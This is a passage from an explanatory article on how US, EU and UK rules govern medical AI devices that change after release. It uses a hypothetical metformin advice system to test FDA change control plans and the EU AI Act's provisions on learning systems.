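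If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the FDA would generally consider the device "adulterated and misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell across state lines. The FDA could also seize the device or seek an injunction.

The plans also affect competitors. Most AI devices reach the American market after their maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has changed under a plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version from before those changes. This only partly limits bio-creep from one product to the next, because a changed version can serve as the comparison once the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

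### Automatic updates

The FDA does not rule out online learning. Its guidance covers changes that software makes automatically, which it calls "continuous learning", including those made continuously as new data arrive. But the FDA promises only to consider plans for such changes. It notes that these plans are more complex, suggests "guardrails" to limit what the software may change, and urges manufacturers to discuss the plans with its staff before applying.

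*Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices* (Paulsen, 2024), a presentation by an FDA official, lists what the agency would probably look at: how specific the changes can be, what limits the manufacturer's plan for changes sets, how the manufacturer will monitor performance across sites, how the label will stay current with automatic changes, and whom the manufacturer will notify if the device does not work as planned.

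In *Final Guidance* (2025), an FDA webinar for manufacturers, officials confirmed that the guidance also applies to generative AI, but they had no specific recommendations for it. Most of the plans the FDA had reviewed were for machine-learning devices, and it had tailored much of its advice to them. A plan is easier to write for a model that outputs a risk score than for agents that write advice and rules in free text.

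### The metformin system under such a plan

Suppose the metformin system is a device, and its manufacturer wants a plan that covers everything the system might learn. The assessments below apply the guidance to this example and are not FDA decisions.

| Change | Could a plan cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain a model on newly confirmed diagnoses | Yes, with a fixed test | This is close to the FDA's own examples |
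| Accept eGFR results from another formula | Probably | It is a limited change to an input |
| Load new editions of named guidelines and drug labels | Probably | The manufacturer can name the sources and prepare a test |
| Update local antibiotic-resistance figures | Probably, as a change at one site | The figures have a fixed form and range |
| Move to a vendor's new language model | Perhaps | The manufacturer must be able to test the model first |
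| Store a free-text rule after any case | Hardly | Nobody can describe the possible rules in advance |
| Start answering patients directly | Probably not | This would change the intended use and bring new risks |

For antibiotics, the plan might let the system lower a drug's ranking when at least 30 local tests show resistance above 20%, but forbid it to add a drug or remove a warning. With these guardrails, the manufacturer could test the system at the extremes of what it might learn. A memory that accepts any sentence has no such limits, so it could store an unsound rule such as "below an eGFR of 30, halve the metformin dose."

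The manufacturer could still use lessons from cases if it collected them offline and the plan covered releasing them as scheduled updates. The FDA might find "rules about kidney drugs" too vague, but it would be reviewing a repeatable procedure with a pass mark, which is much closer to what the guidance describes.

Some changes may be too small to need a plan, because the plans cover only changes that would otherwise require a new application. A manufacturer could argue that storing one case about one patient does not require a new application. That argument is much weaker once the system has stored 6,000 entries, or if it adds a single rule that affects everyone who might take metformin.

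The FDA's example scenarios suggest that it would read a plan strictly. In one, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but needs a new application because it has to judge the results against a different reference standard. Similarly, a manufacturer that had promised to have a specialist panel judge metformin answers could presumably not switch to a language model when the specialists became too busy. In another scenario, the maker of a skin-lesion tool for doctors needs a new application to offer a version to patients, because patients would face risks that the plan had not considered.

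The manufacturer would find it harder to deal with a vendor replacing the language model without notice, because it could not test the new model first and would break its protocol without knowing. This is another reason to hold the model's weights or have a contract that fixes the version.

### Few plans and no generative devices

Few manufacturers have used the plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports on a research letter in JAMA Health Forum by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who found that of 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, only 43 (5.4%) had a plan. The FDA authorised the first of these plans in the third quarter of 2023.

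Of the plans found in FDA databases, 90% reported a list of changes, 83% a protocol, 74% a way of notifying users and 72% an impact assessment. Some of the missing parts may exist in documents that the public cannot see. Among devices with a notification plan, 70% used the label or instructions to announce changes and only 33% used the software's own interface, so a doctor who does not reread the instructions could easily miss a change.

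Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" to improve devices, and say that the barriers have not been identified. Uptake may be low partly because the FDA finalised its guidance only in December 2024. AI devices on the market were still locked at that time, according to Healthcare Dive. Some manufacturers may also have had no significant changes planned. The figure counts only the plans that the FDA authorised, so it is not evidence that the agency rejects many.

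The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology, but the Congressional Research Service reported in June 2026 that none of them appeared to use generative AI. The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in August, and MedTech Dive reported afterwards that no device on the market yet used it in a regulated way. In March the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to a patient-facing generative application from RecovryAI, but that status is meant to speed up development and review and does not authorise sales. A plan can exist only as part of an authorisation, so on this evidence no generative medical system has one.

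Paulsen's presentation suggests that if generative AI raises new questions about safety, a manufacturer may not be able to rely on equivalence to an older device. It would then have to ask the FDA to create a new device type, and the FDA could attach special requirements such as a plan for monitoring performance.

The August paper, which the FDA (2026) announced as a request for feedback, may lead to clearer rules. Lenz (2026) stresses in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the August paper is neither draft nor final guidance. It contains 26 questions, some about systems of agents, and outlines a way to rate risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. By that measure, a system that tells a patient to take metformin is riskier than one that gives a specialist the same advice.

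The FDA's discussion paper also proposes testing a device's competence on benchmarks and then confirming the results in clinical use, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*. Doctors qualify in a similar way and keep learning after their exams. But a system whose memory changes every day would depend heavily on monitoring after release, and the paper suggests stricter monitoring for riskier devices.

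Another proposal would let the company behind a general-purpose model file information about it with the FDA that device manufacturers could use. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use. Each manufacturer would still have to show that its device was safe and effective.

### The European Union and Britain

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates learning more directly than US law does. The Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs a notified body's assessment. The metformin system would probably be high-risk.

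Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain. An agent that stores its own advice about half doses and retrieves it for the next patient seems to be a clear example of such a loop. The Act describes adaptiveness as a capacity to change while in use, so the article would probably still cover a system whose weights are fixed but whose memory grows.

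The article sets no numerical limit and names no method. To show compliance, a developer could cite provenance records, an entry gate that relies on outside evidence, and a rule that the system's own answers never count as confirmation. The developer would struggle to argue that agreement among five copies of one model reduces the risk "as far as possible".

If a developer retrains a frozen system every quarter on the system's own logs, the system might fall outside Article 15(4) because it does not learn in use. It can still repeat the same mistakes. Article 10 partly closes this gap by requiring developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for bias, especially where outputs influence future inputs.

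Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the developer decided on them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The American plan uses the same idea, and free-text rules are difficult to fit under either one because a developer cannot describe a lesson that the system has not yet learned.

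Neither article applies to medical devices yet. Under the Act as adopted, both would apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until as late as August 2028. A month later it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly. A developer planning a system now may therefore be unable to rely on Article 43(4).

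Until then, the relevant law is the Medical Device Regulation, which suits learning systems poorly. In *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR*, Atmaca, Ul Islam and colleagues (2026) compared its requirements with existing standards, drawing on 76 standards and guidance documents. They note a lack of guidance on how to keep validating an adaptive algorithm, and unclear criteria for classifying the risk of AI systems. The regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale, which Atmaca and colleagues take to include checks for drift. But manufacturers have no agreed way to show that a device that changes itself is still the one the notified body assessed. A change exempted by Article 43(4) may also still need the notified body's approval under the Medical Device Regulation.

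Paulsen describes ten principles for machine learning that Britain's device regulator, the MHRA, issued jointly with the FDA and Canada's regulator. One is that developers should monitor models in use and manage the risks of retraining. This is a principle of good practice and does not give a learning system a legal route to the market.

### Too strict, or too narrow?

Some critics think device rules slow useful updates. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, warned in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to good tools and discourage investment. Its members include device manufacturers and AI companies, which have an interest in lighter rules, though it said the framework could be badly calibrated in either direction. Dabek and colleagues' figures give the critics some support.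 If 95% of new AI devices have no plan, their manufacturers may put off improvements that would require a new application.

At least in the United States, a manufacturer with a plan can release a tested version every month without asking the FDA again. Monthly updates were frequent enough in the Perth hospital simulation. The law mainly obstructs unplanned changes after each case, and the medical evidence for those changes is the weakest. For generative systems, the harder step is getting the first authorisation. The Congressional Research Service reports that some stakeholders consider the FDA's current powers flexible enough, since it can exempt some moderate-risk devices from review before sale.

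The opposite criticism is that the rules leave out the systems most people use. A company that sells a general chatbot can say it does not intend the product for diagnosis or treatment, even if many users ask about their medicines. The chatbot may then fall outside device law in the United States and the EU, while a specialised system that gives the same answer about metformin has to comply. The FDA has also recently loosened its guidance on decision-support and wellness software, which may leave more products unregulated as devices.

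Defenders can argue that a test based on intended purpose keeps the FDA from having to approve every search engine and encyclopedia. A company that markets its chatbot for treating disease also cannot escape the test by disclaimer alone. This defence is reasonable, but the definition still does little to protect someone who follows wrong advice from a general chatbot. The EU's AI Act gives makers of general-purpose models some duties, mainly on documentation, copyright and, for the most capable models, serious risks, but it does not require them to show that their models' medical answers are right.

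According to the Congressional Research Service, some people want to regulate generative AI more like a health professional than a device, or to give other agencies a role. Congress has also told the FDA to report on whether it needs new powers to monitor AI devices after release, but such powers alone would not cover a chatbot that the law does not count as a device. In November, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that patients, providers and companies had sent the FDA hundreds of comments on its August paper.
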